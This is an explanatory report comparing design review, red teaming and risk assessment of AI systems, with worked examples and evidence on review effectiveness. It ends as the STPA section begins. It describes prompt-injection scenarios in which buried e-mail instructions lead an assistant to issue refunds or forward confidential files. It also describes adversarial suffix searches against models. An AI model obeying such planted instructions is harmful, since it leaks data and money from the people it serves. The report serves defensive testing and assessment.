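# Design review, red teaming and risk assessment of AI systems: what each finds, and when to use it

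## The three methods and the stages of an AI system's life

Design review, red teaming and risk assessment are three ways to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause harm. In a design review, people from outside the design team check the system's plan against its requirements. In red teaming, people or AI agents attack a working version to try to make it fail. In a risk assessment, analysts list the possible harms, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. All three came to AI from other fields. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of assessment methods, found no standard process or common set of terms.

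A model is the part of an AI system that learns from data. It is a network of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the model together with everything that makes it usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. Many safeguards, such as filters or a rule that a person must approve each payment, are part of the system but not the model.

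### What each method needs and what it produces

Suppose a shop wants an assistant that reads customers' e-mail and issues refunds.

| | Design review | Red teaming | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people examine | The plan: architecture, data, permissions, monitoring | A model or system that runs | The harms the system could cause where people will use it |
| Question | Does the plan meet its requirements, and what is missing? | Can anyone make this fail or cause harm? | How likely and how severe is each harm, and is that acceptable? |
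| Output | A list of faults and changes, and a decision whether to go on | Attacks that worked, with the steps to repeat them | Ranked risks, planned safeguards and a judgement |
| What must exist first | A written plan and requirements | Something to attack, and a definition of failure | A description of the system and its use; measurements, for precise estimates |

Reviewers of the shop's plan have a diagram, a list of permissions and a description of the data, which is enough to ask why a program that reads strangers' e-mail should pay out money without a person's approval. They can ask this before anyone has trained or rented a model, when removing the permission takes one edit to a document. After launch, the same change may mean rewriting software. Engineers put effort into early review because a fault generally takes more work to correct the later it is found. However, reviewers cannot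 learn from the plan how the assistant will behave when it receives an e-mail written to trick it.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes red teaming as testing a system by "methodically probing it as an adversary would". A tester might e-mail an AI assistant a complaint with a buried instruction to refund £500, check whether it issues the refund, then reword the message and try again. Some teams automate this process. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual three parts of an automated setup: an attack model that writes the inputs, the target, and a judge model that evaluates the target's responses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions for testers to answer before they begin, including which artefact they are testing, which threat model they are following (the account of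 who could cause harm and how), and what will count as success.

Red-teaming practice varies widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and some instructions did not state what would count as harmful. A company's claim to have "red-teamed" a product therefore means little without details of the exercise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also points out that an attack can prove that a weakness exists, but its failure does not prove that there is none. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) recommends treating red-teaming results as a snapshot under specific conditions.

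Risk assessment has a more standard structure. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, follow the international standard ISO 31000, which divides the work into identifying risks, analysing them and evaluating whether they are acceptable. They review ten techniques, drawing on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. In the fishbone method, analysts start from a harm (the shop pays out thousands in false refunds) and work backwards, repeatedly asking how it might occur. In a bow tie analysis, they draw the causes on one side of the event and the consequences on the other, and mark the controls that should block each path. A risk matrix ranks the risks by likelihood and consequence.

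Risk assessment can be done entirely on paper, and usually begins that way. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, risk assessments tend to take place early in a system's development and typically end in a document that the assessors revisit at a fixed point or when the system changes significantly. In a survey that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build AI with human-level general ability should assess risks before deployment, and 94% thought they should also do so before training.

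But an assessment on paper tends to yield words like "unlikely". A figure takes measurements. For the shop, the expected monthly loss from false refunds is roughly

attacks per month × share of attacks that succeed × average loss per success.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system receives 500 hostile e-mails a month, 0.2% of them succeed, and each success leads to a £200 refund. The expected loss is then £200 a month. A red team can estimate the success rate, but only for its own attacks, which may succeed more or less often than the fraudsters'. The number of hostile e-mails has to come from another source, such as records of past fraud, and nobody knows it before launch.

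### The seven stages

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of an AI system into six steps, from collecting data to monitoring after deployment, and notes that the steps often overlap. Comparing the three methods requires slightly different stages, because some useful questions come up before any data are collected and a developer's staff often use a model well before the public does.

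1. Planning: the organisation decides what problem to solve, whether AI is a sensible way to solve it, and what the system must never do.
2. Design: engineers choose the architecture, the data, the permissions and the means of monitoring.
3. Training: the developer decides what the model learns from, which behaviour to reward, and when test results are good enough to stop.
4. Internal deployment: the developer decides which of its own staff and systems may use the model, and with what access.
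5. Release: the developer decides who outside the company gets access and in what form, from a trial with a few customers to a download that nobody can recall.
6. Operation: the operator decides, from monitoring and users' reports, when to change, restrict or withdraw the system.
7. Retirement: the operator decides what to do with stored data and logs, and where to move the people and programs that depend on the system.

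Internal deployment is easy to overlook. Leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they offer the public, and outsiders know little about how the companies use them.

When red teaming can begin depends on whether a company trains its own model. If it does, its testers have nothing to attack until training produces a first version. The shop rents its model, so its testers can attack a prototype while the design can still change.

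### Why a trained model differs from ordinary software

In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the line of code that authorises a refund and read the conditions under which it runs. Nobody writes such a line in a modern AI model. Developers instead show the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network whenever it makes a mistake. This first phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next phase, post-training, developers refine the model further, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not. Any rules the model learns are spread across its connection strengths, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

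The plan for a model therefore specifies what will go into it and what it is meant to do, but not what it will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model does what they intended. A reviewer at the design stage can check the data sources and safeguards, but has to treat any claim about the model's abilities as a forecast.

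A model's abilities also keep changing after training. Developers add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, keep notes, browse the web or operate a computer, which turns a model that answers questions into an agent that acts. Performance improves too when a model gets more computing time per answer. Further training can change behaviour in ways that standard tests miss. In one study described in the *International AI Safety Report*, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks (standardised tests) as more reliable models. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to retest safeguards whenever they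 change the training data or the safeguards, train the model further, add a tool, or build the model into a larger system.

### Where the methods came from

Design review comes from engineering projects too large to check only at the end. US defence procurement still uses a series of these reviews. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* lists several, including a requirements review, a preliminary design review, a critical design review and a production readiness review. Managers use them to set the technical baseline and judge how mature and risky the design is.

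Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for its opponent. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had teams probe classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired similar groups, called "tiger teams". The term passed from computer security to AI. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* describes the event that made it famous, a 2023 competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by revealing a fake credit card number.

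Numerical risk analysis developed in aerospace and nuclear power. By 1971 NASA and aircraft makers had developed fault trees, diagrams from which engineers calculate the probability that a chain of equipment failures ends in an accident. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactors were safe, and a three-year, $3 million study applied the method to meltdowns. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that the 1975 study presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than its thin data supported. An outside committee called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator error contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Although the study's probabilities were unreliable, its fault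 trees had correctly identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

AI is at an early stage of the same development. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI "very nascent". It also pointed to the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that aviation and medical device developers must make to show that a product stays within the regulator's limits.

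### Red teaming and capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model is able to do. CSET observes that people often use the term interchangeably with red teaming, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats red teams as one method of capability evaluation, slower and more expensive than benchmarks but more accurate. The distinction is useful because the two can give different results. A model may be able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but refuse every request for help, while another may be easily tricked but have nothing dangerous to offer. For misuse, the concern is a model that has both the ability and weak safeguards, and identifying one requires both kinds of test.

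The Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring a model's maximum capability, with every available aid, before the developer adds safeguards, to learn which safeguards it needs. Tests of the safeguards come afterwards. The Forum distinguishes red teaming by how adversarial it is, meaning how far the testers simulate a particular kind of attacker. Red teamers can also look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, gives persuasion as an example. As chatbots became more persuasive, the team had to work out how someone might use that maliciously before anyone could measure it.

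Neither a high capability score nor a successful attack shows how much a model adds to what people could already do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and reports for rarely including a comparison with ordinary tools such as web search. Researchers can measure the difference with an uplift study, in which one group uses the model, another uses only web search, and both attempt the same task. A cheaper substitute is to compare a new model's scores with those of earlier models and infer whether the risk has risen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this approach as common.

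### How the methods feed one another

The red team takes its targets from the threat model written during design review. When the red team finds a weakness, evaluators can measure systematically how often it occurs and whether a fix works. Those measurements then go into the risk assessment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through this last step for an AI assistant that novices might misuse. Its red teamers get at least as much access to the model and its safeguards as real novices would have, along with the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. Their estimate of the effort needed to get past the safeguards should therefore be too low, if anything, rather than too high.

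Later findings also feed back into earlier work. Designers return to the plan when a risk is unacceptable, and Majumdar and colleagues say every weakness found in a model should prompt a reassessment of the whole system's risks. Because the methods inform each other, the boundaries between them blur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, treats red teaming as one of many tools for risk analysis.

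### What "red teaming" should mean

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have adopted the term "red teaming" but lost the idea behind it. They describe red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should challenge a project's assumptions from the start, including the assumption that the project needs AI at all. They say that testing something already built "misses the point", and they propose red teaming at seven stages from inception to retirement.

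Security specialists have a different complaint, that testers who merely prompt a chatbot until it produces something harmful are not breaking into anything. CSET and Koessler and Schuett both report the view that "boundary or stress testing" would be a better name for this work. Some practitioners also say that red teaming does not always have to be adversarial.

Majumdar and colleagues' broader use of "red teaming" has a precedent in the US Army's red-teaming school at Fort Leavenworth, which taught officers to question plans. A team that first hears criticism after training has also missed the easiest time to change course. But that is a reason to question the plan early, whatever the questioning is called. Questioning a plan and attacking a system need different things to start and produce different evidence. Questioning produces arguments, which colleagues may dispute, while an attack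 produces a failure that they can try to repeat. Most current research, including the work that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, also uses "red teaming" in the narrower sense of attacking a system.

From here on, red teaming means attacking something that runs, whether a model partway through training or a finished product with all its tools and filters. Questioning a project from its conception counts as design review.

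## Arguments about what each method can show and when to use it

Barry Boehm, of the American defence contractor TRW, made the most influential case that early design review saves costly corrections later. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) wrote that the most important message about reliable software is to "get the errors out early", and gave two reasons. First, people on large projects make most of their mistakes in the requirements and design, before anyone writes code. Second, correcting such a mistake late means reworking and retesting everything built on it, including the training material.

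Boehm's cost curve drew on projects at TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. Nearly two decades later, Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" as expensive as doing so during requirements and design. They had added "often" because the ratio varied between systems. For small, non-critical systems it was nearer five to one. Good architecture lowered it even for large critical systems, by confining most fixes to one small module.

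### The evidence on late changes

The curve has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the citations and found that nearly all of them led to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related works, whose underlying data nobody can now check. One table they examined listed nine "studies" of the effect, of which only one used real project data and four were fictitious examples. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), the writer Laurent Bossavit says that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited and that one of them found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction. Another popular set of ratios is attributed to the "IBM Systems Science Institute". *Rubric*, an online check of that source, reports that the institute was a corporate training programme and that any data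 behind the ratios date from 1981 or earlier.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. All teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time and every defect, and a coach checks the logs. The researchers could therefore see the phases in which each defect entered the project and was removed, and roughly how long the removal took.

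In this study, resolution time did not increase greatly when defects were found later. Defects that entered with the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to resolve at the requirements review, 10 minutes when developers tested their own code, 33 minutes when the team combined the pieces, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. The only comparison that passed the statistical tests was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to resolve at the requirements review and 24 minutes in the developers' own tests.

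This is strong evidence against a hundredfold law, but weaker evidence against a modest rise. The times varied so much that a doubling could easily have gone undetected. For requirements defects, the 90th percentile time rose from 42 minutes at the first review to 126 minutes in system tests. The records also stop before delivery, while Boehm and Basili's factor of 100 applies after it, and the analysis ignores how severe each defect was. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still hold for very large systems and basic architecture. On an aircraft carrier, for example, a bad early decision about the ship's design may be too expensive to reverse, although engineers can easily revise the software for a radar display.

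A smaller analysis, Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), did find a rise. Across 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project, fixing time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and discovery, so a defect that survived four phases took about twice as long to fix as one that survived one. The post also points out that finding defects early takes effort, which the usual argument leaves out. People who will not read a requirements document carefully may be willing to try a running program.

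### Is a trained model a different case?

None of these projects involved a trained model, where a fault may lie in the data or the rewards and the thorough remedy is to train again. Retraining can be very expensive and slow. The estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. A developer who discovers at the end of such a run that the data plan was wrong could lose most of a year.

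However, the final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final runs of released models. The final runs' share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Much of the rest pays for trial runs, generated data and unreleased models. A developer therefore has many cheaper chances to notice a fault before starting the final run, if someone looks for it.

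Some late fixes do not require retraining. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that lasted through several releases. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the cause only after GPT-5.4. It had rewarded playful language to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of all answers but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to answers without it, partly because OpenAI reused model outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. When that model showed the same habit, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to avoid mentioning goblins.

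Adding an instruction is about as easy as a late fix can be, and it was enough for a harmless quirk. But it suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that switches the instruction off, so this kind of fix would be a poor safeguard against a dangerous tendency. A design review probably would not have caught the fault either, since a plan to reward a playful style looks reasonable on paper. OpenAI found the faulty reward by comparing training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs that did not, which requires a model in training.

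Even within training, acting earliest is not always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They began adding safety material, such as refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, at different points in training. With ordinary text generation, the safest models straight after this training were those that began getting the material after 20% or 60% of the text. The model that saw only harmless text throughout was the least safe. But with a search method that steers away from text the model itself flags as unsafe, starting at the beginning worked best. A reviewer could hardly have predicted these results from the training plan. The reviewer could, however, ask for a small trial before the large run, because a developer who has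 passed the best starting point cannot go back without repeating part of the training.

The cost argument therefore supports early review of decisions that are hard to reverse. For a company that trains its own model, these include the choice of training data and rewards. They also include releasing a model for anyone to download and granting permissions that other programs will come to depend on. The argument gives little reason to spend weeks debating the wording of an instruction or the threshold of a filter when engineers could build a prototype and try several versions in an afternoon.

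### Red teaming from inception to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues would have the red team do the early questioning. Their seven stages differ slightly from the ones used here, with a separate stage for data but none for a developer's internal use of a model before release. The last column below is an addition to their proposal.

| Stage | What the red team would question | What exists to attack |
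|---|---|---|
| Inception | Does the problem need AI? Whom could the project harm, and what must the system never do? | Nothing |
| Design | How could the parts interact badly? Will users trust the system too much? Are monitoring and controls built in? | At most a prototype |
| Data | Whom do the data leave out? Could someone poison them, or identify people in them? | The data stores and pipelines |
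| Development | Could outside code or a stolen password corrupt the model? What did an interrupted training run do to it? | Development tools and early versions |
| Deployment | Can staff undo a failed update? What happens under heavy load, or when an outside service fails? | The complete system |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice a slow decline? Do false alarms teach staff to ignore real ones? | The live system and its alarms |
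| Retirement | What personal data remain in backups? Which safety-critical routines still depend on the system? | Backups and leftover connections |

Many of these questions would never occur to someone whose task is to make a chatbot misbehave. A hospital might switch off an old triage program, for example, and only then learn that another department's alerts relied on it. Majumdar and colleagues want the team to include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field of use as well as engineers, and to ask, without blaming anyone, what "we did, or did not do" that could lead to failure in real conditions. Attacks on the model itself are a second, narrower level of the same programme.

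Red teaming defined this broadly includes design review. A company that held one sceptical meeting at inception and a company that ran ten thousand attacks could both say they red-teamed their product. Majumdar and colleagues themselves cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which treats AI red teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation. CISA's view is hard to reconcile with an exercise that starts before there is anything to test.

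Using a single team still has some merit. A person who argued in the design meeting that the assistant should not have access to the payroll will know where to attack once the prototype runs. But the team's reports should state which findings came from argument and which from an attack. Majumdar and colleagues do not compare projects that followed their scheme with projects that did not, and they warn that practices from computer security may not transfer fully to AI. For now, their list is most useful as a set of questions to ask at each stage.

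### What a clean test proves

Once testers have something to attack, they may run hundreds of attacks and see none succeed. How much such a result proves is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a system fails on a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test of 300 attempts without a failure would therefore be surprising if the true rate were above 1%. In general, n attempts without a failure are consistent with any rate up to about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Drug regulators rely on the same "rule of three", which, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in the trials.

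The limit is not an estimate. The true rate after 300 clean attempts might be zero, or it might be 0.9%, and the test cannot tell these apart. The difference matters a great deal if attackers can try many times:

| Clean independent trials | Highest failure rate left open | Chance, at that rate, that at least one of 1,000 attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
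| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance is below 100% because some runs of 1,000 contain two or three successes and others contain none. About 700 tries give a 50% chance, and 3,000 give 95%. Testers who made 300 attempts against the same system would have a 74% chance of finding nothing, so the system would probably pass a careful test even though a patient attacker would probably break it.

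All of this assumes that trials are independent, like throws of a die, but real attacks are not. Testers often write a few attacks and reword each one many times. Suppose 300 prompts consist of ten basic tricks in thirty wordings each, and a system that resists a trick in one wording resists it in all. The testers have then effectively run only ten trials. If none of the ten tricks works, it is still possible that about 26% of such tricks would.

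Attackers also learn from failure. Sam and colleagues tested their models with an algorithm that searches for a string of characters which, added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. An attacker who works like this builds on earlier attempts, so the success rate on the first attempt is a poor guide to the rate on the thousandth. Once a string works, other people can copy it, and a success rate of one in 1,000 may rise to nearly 100%.

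Dependence between attempts sometimes helps the defender. If half of a company's customers use a setting that blocks an attack completely, and the attack succeeds once in 500 attempts against the other half, the average success rate is still one in 1,000. But an attacker who picks one customer at random and tries 1,000 times now has a 43% chance of success, because the attack never works on half of the customers. An operator can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker with a one-in-1,000 method and a single account has only a 2% chance.

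Testers may also fail to recognise a successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked when they report no side effects. The same question applies to an automated judge that scores attacks. If the judge misses half of the successful attacks, 300 clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 2%, rather than 1%.

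A test result also applies only to the set-up that was tested, as CSET's advice to treat it as a snapshot implies. In experiments by Sam and colleagues, the best time to introduce safety material shifted after the researchers trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems. A company that tests one configuration and sells another cannot assume that the result holds for the one it sells.

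### A worked example: the e-mail assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads mail from outside, can open private files and can send messages. A stranger could send an e-mail with a buried instruction to find the contracts folder and forward it. With invented figures, two such e-mails arrive each day, 2% of them succeed, and a success costs $50,000 on average. The expected annual loss is

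2 × 365 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $730,000.

That is nearly 15 leaks a year, and the first would arrive after about 25 days on average.

Design reviewers don't need any of these numbers, because the list of permissions already shows that the assistant can read text from strangers, open confidential files and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the route. Permission to send is probably the easiest to give up, since the assistant can write drafts for the employee to send. A busy employee might still send a draft without noticing a confidential paragraph in it, and the reviewers cannot say how often that would happen.

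Other changes act on different parts of the multiplication:

| Change | Effect | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $730,000 |
| Add a filter for hostile mail | Success rate falls from 2% to 0.5% | $182,500 |
| Keep the most sensitive files out of reach | Average loss falls from $50,000 to $10,000 | $146,000 |
| Remove permission to send | Automatic forwarding becomes impossible | $0 by this route |

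The 2% comes from the red team. If it is based on 6 successes in 300 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, which puts the annual loss between about $250,000 and $1.6 million. If all 300 attempts had failed, the true rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, for a loss of $365,000 a year. After the reviewers have removed the permission, the red team can also check whether the assistant really has lost the ability to send, or can still get a file out by attaching it to a calendar invitation.

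The risk assessment provides the estimates of exposure and loss. Analysts can estimate the number of hostile e-mails from the company's mail records, though it may rise above two a day once more attackers learn that the attack works. For the loss, they need to know how losses are distributed, as well as the average. Suppose that 99% of leaks cost $10,000 and 1% cost $4 million. The average is still about $50,000 per leak, and the expected loss is still about $730,000 a year. But in most years the company would lose around $150,000, and in roughly one year out of seven it would lose $4 million or more, which it might not survive even if it could absorb the smaller loss.

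Analysts can also use the assessment to work out how much red teaming would be enough. If automatic sending saves the company $100,000 a year, the feature pays for itself only when fewer than 0.27% of hostile e-mails succeed. To show that the rate is that low, the red team would need to try about 1,100 substantially different attacks and have all of them fail. The analysts can calculate this from rough figures before anyone writes a hostile e-mail. If the company cannot afford a test of that size, it has a good reason to remove the permission at the design stage.

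## Experiments on reviewing designs

In the e-mail assistant example, the list of permissions made the danger easy to spot. Real plans can run to dozens of pages, and reviewers overlook things. Researchers have measured the share of problems reviewers find and compared reading a program with running it. Most of the controlled evidence comes from ordinary software, so applying it to AI requires some care.

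### How a review runs

The procedure for AI systems borrows from information security. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, describes a design review that traces where the data come from, what happens to them, and where the predictions and logs end up. The reviewers need a written statement of the system's purpose, a diagram of its data flows and a record of every data source. In a more mature organisation they should also get datasheets, which describe a dataset and its known problems, or model cards, which do the same for a model. If the designers decided that the data needed no cleaning or correction, the documents should explain why.

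Galinkin proposes five questions. The right-hand column applies them to the shop's refund assistant.

| Question | What it might bring up at the shop |
|---|---|
| How will staff notice that incoming data have drifted from what the model was built for? | In January many e-mails come from people who received a gift and did not pay for it. |
| Can staff use the logs to find a bad output that someone reports? | A customer disputes a refusal, and nobody has kept the order record that the assistant read. |
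| Which inputs does the model get, and could any of them cause trouble? | The customer's postcode adds little and could lead to worse treatment of some districts. |
| Should the system use other data sources? | The courier's records would show whether the parcel arrived. |
| Which actions follow automatically from the output? | The assistant pays every refund at once, whatever the amount. |

Several kinds of people have to attend, because no one person can answer all five questions. For the shop, they would probably be the engineer who drew up the plan, someone who handles fraud, someone from customer service, a lawyer, and an engineer from another team to lead the questioning. Galinkin wants people from across the organisation to help list the possible harms, but concedes that most organisations lack staff with the skills to evaluate these models.

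The review is one step in a cycle of five:

1. Planning and review: before anyone writes code, the team looks back at earlier findings and decides what to do if it has to switch the system off.
2. Design review: reviewers examine the data, the model and everything around it.
3. Harm modelling: while engineers train and test the model, staff work through "what if" scenarios and prepare safeguards.
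4. Penetration testing: testers attack the complete system, looking for harm to its users as well as ways to break in.
5. Incident response: when something goes wrong, staff limit the damage, find the cause and return to the first step.

The cycle can also end at the first step, if the team concludes that it should not use AI.

Security specialists disagree about whether threat modelling should come before or after the design review. Some put it first so that reviewers know the threats before they judge the design. Galinkin considers both orders valid but puts it second, because a system that nobody has designed yet has too many possible threats for a list of them to be useful. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen similarly recommend starting as soon as a first sketch of the architecture exists, since a system that keeps all its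 data in one place has different weaknesses from one that spreads it out. A sensible compromise is to agree on the unacceptable outcomes before the design starts, which needs no diagram, and then use the first sketch to trace how they could happen.

### STRIDE, a checklist of threats

Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, cite four questions that Shostack, a specialist in the field, uses to guide the work: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? STRIDE, a technique from Microsoft, is a systematic way to answer the second. Its name is made up of the initials of six types of threat:

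| Threat | Meaning | Example from the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster writes in a real customer's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone edits an order record to raise the price paid |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies having received a refund, and there is no log |
| Information disclosure | Exposing private data | The assistant quotes another customer's address |
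| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Thousands of long e-mails block the queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A buried instruction lets a stranger trigger a payment |

In the first of the analysis's four steps, the analysts draw a data-flow diagram, which shows external entities (people or systems outside the one being analysed), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. For the refund assistant, the diagram might have two external entities (the customer and the payment company), one process (the assistant), one data store (the order records) and four flows (the customer's e-mail, the reply, the look-up of an order and the payment instruction). The analysts also write down their assumptions, for example that nobody can read the shop's internal traffic.

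In the second step, the analysts match each element with the threats that can affect it. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes to all six threats. Data stores and flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The shop's eight elements therefore produce 2 × 2 + 6 + 3 + 4 × 3 = 25 combinations to check.

Next, the analysts look up each combination in a catalogue of "threat trees", which break a general threat into specific ones. For example, the tree for tampering with a data flow includes the threat of an attacker intercepting messages between two parties. The analysts discard any threat that their assumptions rule out. Finally, they document each remaining threat and a way to prevent or detect it.

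### How much the analysts missed

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams used it to analyse a publishing system for a digital newspaper, which had about 50 pages of documentation. They had three lectures, a four-hour supervised session and about ten days to finish at home. This was more training than most practitioners at Microsoft received. Two security experts checked the teams' reports against the threats in the STRIDE catalogue that applied to the system.

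In 25 person-hours, the average team found 21 correct threats, missed 39, and reported 5 incorrect ones. Counting only the time spent finding threats, not writing them up, the teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct, but they found only 36% of all the correct threats.

In the third year, another 16 students, in four teams, analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. They found 0.5 threats an hour and 31% of the total. This small sample gives no sign that a more finished design is easier to review.

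Results varied widely between teams. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the students did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them. A review team's confidence is therefore poor evidence that its list is complete.

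Adding a second team might help more than giving the first team more hours. If each team finds 36% of the threats, and the teams miss threats independently, two teams together find 1 − 0.64² = 59% and three find 74%. In practice some threats are harder for everybody, which lowers the combined figures. But when Scandariato and colleagues looked at the two categories with the most missed threats, they found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. The students seemed overwhelmed by the number of possibilities, and different teams overlooked different threats.

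The participants were students working on a single system, and professionals may do better, though there is some evidence that practitioners struggle too. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a case study of five development projects at one company, in which researchers identified 21 challenges to threat modelling.

The experiment also suggests that a structured review is better than none. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams wrote down the system's security requirements. All four neglected authentication (checking that users are who they claim to be), although the instructors had explicitly asked about it. After the analysis, they required strong passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of suspicious logins. The teams may have improved partly because they knew the system better by then. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that spent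 more time on the system without using STRIDE.

Analysts' assumptions can also cause them to miss threats. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions from 96 analyses of the same system. Analysts used them mainly to exclude threats. This is often reasonable, as nobody can investigate everything. But if the shop's analysts assume that an e-mail is only text for the assistant to read, they rule out the threat of a buried instruction before they reach the checklist. The reviewers should therefore check the list of assumptions as carefully as the list of threats.

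### STPA, a map of who controls what

STRIDE is designed to find threats from attackers, but the refund assistant could also lose the shop money because a manager misunderstood a report. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that covers such cases. Engineers use it in aviation, the car industry, rail and defence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages, which work as follows for the shop.

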